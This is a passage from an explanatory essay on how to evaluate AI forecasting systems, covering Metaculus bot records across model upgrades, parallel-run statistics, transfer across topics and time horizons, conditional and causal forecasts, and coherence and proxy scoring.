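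Katsagounos and colleagues put the odds of passing the first stage by chance at about 1 in 50 million, so they treat the two as real superforecasters. That calculation assumes that a participant's rank on one question is independent of their rank on the next. But someone who always forecasts 0% gets a perfect score on every question that resolves "no", and could qualify just by doing that if nearly all the questions resolved "no". The same rule applied to the top quarter confirmed 38 of a possible 49 people, which is far more consistency than the Good Judgment Project's correlations would suggest. A stable habit of giving extreme forecasts could explain this consistency as well as skill does.

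### What an AI record belongs to

A superforecaster is still the same person a year later, but a developer can change an AI system's model, its scaffold or both. Metaculus's own bots help separate the effects of these changes, because Metaculus kept their basic prompt nearly unchanged from 2024 while swapping in new models.

| Season | Metaculus bot | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
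| Fourth quarter of 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| Second quarter of 2025 | o3 | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | AskNews research bot | 10th |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot using o3 placed second, while the GPT-4o bot, which had placed fourth three quarters earlier, placed 82nd. At that time, a good record depended mainly on the model, so it was little help in predicting how the same scaffold would perform with a different one. By spring 2026, many outside developers had overtaken the simple bots using models that were available to both, so the scaffold accounted for more of a good record than before.

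Scaffolds can also change without the developer doing anything. GreeneiBot2's developer says that it gets news from AskNews and does further research with Perplexity and GPT-5. If one of those suppliers updates its service in March, the forecasts from February come from a slightly different system than later ones.

A track record may also reflect the skill of the people who build the system. Three of the ten bots on the spring 2026 team had also been on the team in the second quarter of 2025. If Metaculus had picked the spring team at random, you would expect fewer than one to return. Cassi and Mantic, which had bots in the spring top ten, also had bots among the leaders in the summer Metaculus Cup standings that de Neufville reports. These developers have presumably replaced their models, so their continued success suggests that they are good at choosing and testing new ones, though any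 particular upgrade could still fail.

### When an old record still counts

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 a month later. At 100 questions a quarter, a live track record for GPT-5.1 would have covered about 30 questions when GPT-5.2 came out, and few of them would have resolved.

How much the old record is worth depends on how much upgrades usually change the system's accuracy. Call the typical change κ, and assume that upgrades are as likely to hurt as to help. If the system's lead over a reference forecaster has a standard deviation of s from question to question, then n questions on the old version are worth

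s²/(s²/n + κ²)

questions on the new one. With an s of 0.10 and a κ of 0.01, a record of 800 questions shrinks to about 90. Even an endless record would be worth only 100, because the uncertainty about the upgrade remains. If κ is 0.003, as it might be after a small bug fix, the 800 questions are still worth about 465.

A developer can estimate κ from its past upgrades, and a buyer should ask for that estimate. Without one, the buyer can reasonably give the old record substantial weight after a minor repair, but very little after the developer switches to another company's model, changes the search system or trains the model on forecasting.

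A parallel run gives better evidence. The developer keeps the old version running and has both versions forecast the same new questions before the outcomes exist. Because the two versions usually give similar probabilities, most of the luck cancels. If they typically differ by five percentage points on events with even odds, it takes about 150 questions to show that the new version is no more than 0.01 worse in Brier score. If they differ by ten points, it takes about 620. (Both figures assume that the versions are in fact equally accurate, and give the test 80% power.)

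A parallel run is easy to arrange because the human experts don't have to take part. Suppose the old version has been compared with professionals on 800 live questions, and then runs beside its successor on 150 new ones, where the two versions' scores typically differ by five points. Adding the variances of the two comparisons shows that the new version starts with the equivalent of a record of about 340 questions. The errors accumulate with each upgrade, so after four upgrades, each with its own 150-question parallel run, the original record is equivalent to only about 130 questions.

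In spring 2026, Metaculus in effect carried out a large parallel run by giving 65 of its bots the same prompt and questions. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.5 points at its ordinary setting and 8.6 with high reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 6.2 to 8.9 with more reasoning. OpenAI's o3, released eight months before GPT-5.2, averaged 8.5. The uncertainty intervals for these scores all overlap, so the differences may be luck. But the reasoning setting could easily matter as much as the model version, and a developer that lowers it to save money should treat the result as a new version.

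A parallel run compares two versions only on the kinds of question it includes. Versions that agree closely on next month's elections may disagree widely about technology in 2040, and neither the old record nor the parallel run would show which to believe.

### Topics the benchmarks rarely cover

Paleka and colleagues doubt that success on current benchmarks shows a general ability to forecast, partly because the questions are spread unevenly across topics. They reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions from 2024. More than half concerned security and defence, and 3,220 of those came from a single conflict database, with templates asking whether violence in a region would increase. Only 297 were about health care and biology, and 215 of these came from Wikipedia. Prediction markets are skewed too, with sports making up about half of the Polymarket questions in the count. Manifold's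 users also bet on personal matters, such as whether someone will go to the gym.

A test that covers some topics much more than others can still measure a general skill. Paleka and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a standard image set for testing image recognition, has a great many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learned visual features that were useful elsewhere. They see little evidence so far that forecasting benchmarks work the same way.

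Evidence from human forecasters suggests that accuracy partly carries over to new subjects. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. For discrimination, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, the correlation was 0.31. Luck in both sets of forecasts lowers these figures, so the true correlations are probably higher. An AI system's accuracy might carry over better than a person's because the system was trained on text about every subject, or worse if its developer tuned it to the questions in one tournament.

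An average score can hide a failure to transfer even when the benchmark includes the right questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 events with even odds and 50 rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others, and averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the score on the even-odds events from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster looks clearly better because its score is lower, although an insurer worried about disasters should hire the first.

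Calibration can also mislead a buyer. Suppose 100 cardinals could each become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. That forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true rather than one in ten. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, with separate results by topic and time horizon. Even then, forecasts of disasters remain hard to test, because a record that includes thirty disasters may take decades to build.

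### Longer horizons

Most of the evidence on forecasting by people and AI covers weeks or months. Half of the Good Judgment Project's 481 questions lasted 81 days or less, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites results for superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament opened in January, and its questions resolved by May. By contrast, forecasting whether colds will halve by 2040 means predicting about fourteen years ahead.

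In Tetlock's study, experts' short-term and long-term calibration had a correlation of 0.53, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. Experts who did better on short-term questions tended to do better on long-term ones too, but many changed rank. An expert one standard deviation above the mean in short-term discrimination would, on average, have been less than half a standard deviation above it in long-term discrimination.

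A correlation of this kind also measures only the forecasters' relative accuracy. It can be high even if all of them are less accurate at long range and the best is too inaccurate to be useful.

Developers can partly check whether accuracy carries over to longer horizons by asking about the same quantity at several dates, as ForecastBench does. If a system beats the base rate by 0.05 at one month, 0.03 at six months and 0.01 at two years, a buyer has good reason not to rely on it for forecasts fourteen years ahead. A steady advantage up to two years ahead would be encouraging, but the system's accuracy beyond that would still be a guess.

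In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one aim was to find out whether people's short-term accuracy is linked to their long-term forecasts. Such a link would help someone decide whose view of the distant future to prefer, but it couldn't show that the preferred view is right, because a group can share a mistake about 2100 that has no effect on its forecasts for 2025.

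### Conditional and causal questions

Many decisions depend on what would happen under different policies. Alexander's November 2026 list of remaining challenges starts with conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer them. About a year before that list, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark was a few months away.

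Conditional questions take longer to test because a tester can score only those whose condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a test that needs 780 scored questions has to start with about 3,900.

Comparing two policies is harder still, because only one of them happens. Suppose the true chance of a crash is 30% if one party wins and 25% if the other does. A system that forecasts 35% and 20% is only five points off in each case, but it triples the election's apparent effect, from 5 points to 15. Just detecting errors of five points takes about 3,100 scored questions on events with even odds.

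Even an accurate conditional forecast can be a bad guide to action. Alexander gives the example of voters who turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak. A crash is then more likely if the Democrats win, though their victory doesn't cause it. An AI forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by adding the state of the economy and other background facts to the forecast's conditions. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people to work through but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

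The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see how often each outcome follows from each choice, including choices not made in the original game. A system whose forecasts treat correlation as causation in the game is unlikely to do better with real economies. Success in the game would be weaker evidence of how a system would perform on real economies, because a game has fixed rules that a model may have learned, and nobody can rerun an economy to check whether the skill carries over.

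### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander's list also includes forecasts of AI itself, where people with excellent records have done badly. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening during the year at only 5%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

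*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, including the arrival of chatbots and then of AI agents, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo attributes this to extending trend lines, which he says works well for AI capabilities but badly for political change.

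These cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because almost every forecast about AI over those 18 months depended on how fast AI would improve. A forecaster who misjudged that would get dozens of questions wrong. Some experts Alexander mentions don't accept that AI is a special case. Still, someone deciding on AI policy would be unwise to choose a forecasting system for its record on elections, because even a shorter record on AI would be much more relevant.

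### Evidence before the outcomes are known

A buyer can look for signs of trouble in a forecast about 2040 without waiting for the outcome. The simplest sign is inconsistency. Suppose a system gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100%, but they exceed it by 10 points. Lowering each forecast by five points would improve the combined Brier score of the two answers by exactly 0.10²/2 = 0.005, whether or not the event happens. That is 0.0025 per answer, the same as the penalty for a five-point error.

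Many checks test whether forecasts are coherent. For example, an event can't be more likely by 2035 than by 2040, and two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. People who do well on these checks also tend to forecast well. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated at −0.50 with forecasting errors on 11 questions.

Consistency is less informative for AI systems, because a developer can add a program that adjusts the forecasts until they fit together. They will then pass every check whether or not the model understands the subject. Even a system that gives 50% to every event and to its opposite passes the check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. Passing these checks is therefore only weak evidence for a system, although failing them is good evidence against it.

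Another early sign is how much forecasts change over time. Human forecasters who made larger revisions tended to be less accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between revision size and later error. A buyer could ask an AI system the same long-range question every week for two months. If the answer moves from 7% to 20% and back with no relevant news, at least some of those forecasts were wrong.

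A tester can also compare a system with forecasters whose accuracy is already known. Proxy scoring uses the squared distance between a forecast and the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome. In theory this requires far fewer questions, because it removes the luck in how events turn out. For example, if the crowd is typically five points off in random directions, it takes about eight questions instead of 780 to tell apart the forecasters who say 50% and 60% when events have even odds.

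But this depends entirely on the crowd's errors being random. If the crowd leans towards 55%, the two forecasters tie, and if it leans any further, the worse one scores better. With real forecasters and 30 questions, the person with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions in about 65% of comparisons. In another study, proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. Proxy scores also can't show that a system is better than the crowd, because any disagreement with the crowd lowers the system's score. A system that copies the crowd's forecast gets a perfect score.

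The three similar forecasts for the question about colds would do well on a proxy score. The foundation could learn more by asking FutureSearch, Preseen and the human forecaster about nearer-term steps, such as whether a promising treatment will enter a large clinical trial by the end of 2027. Those answers would be known in a year or so and would at least test all three forecasters on the right subject.
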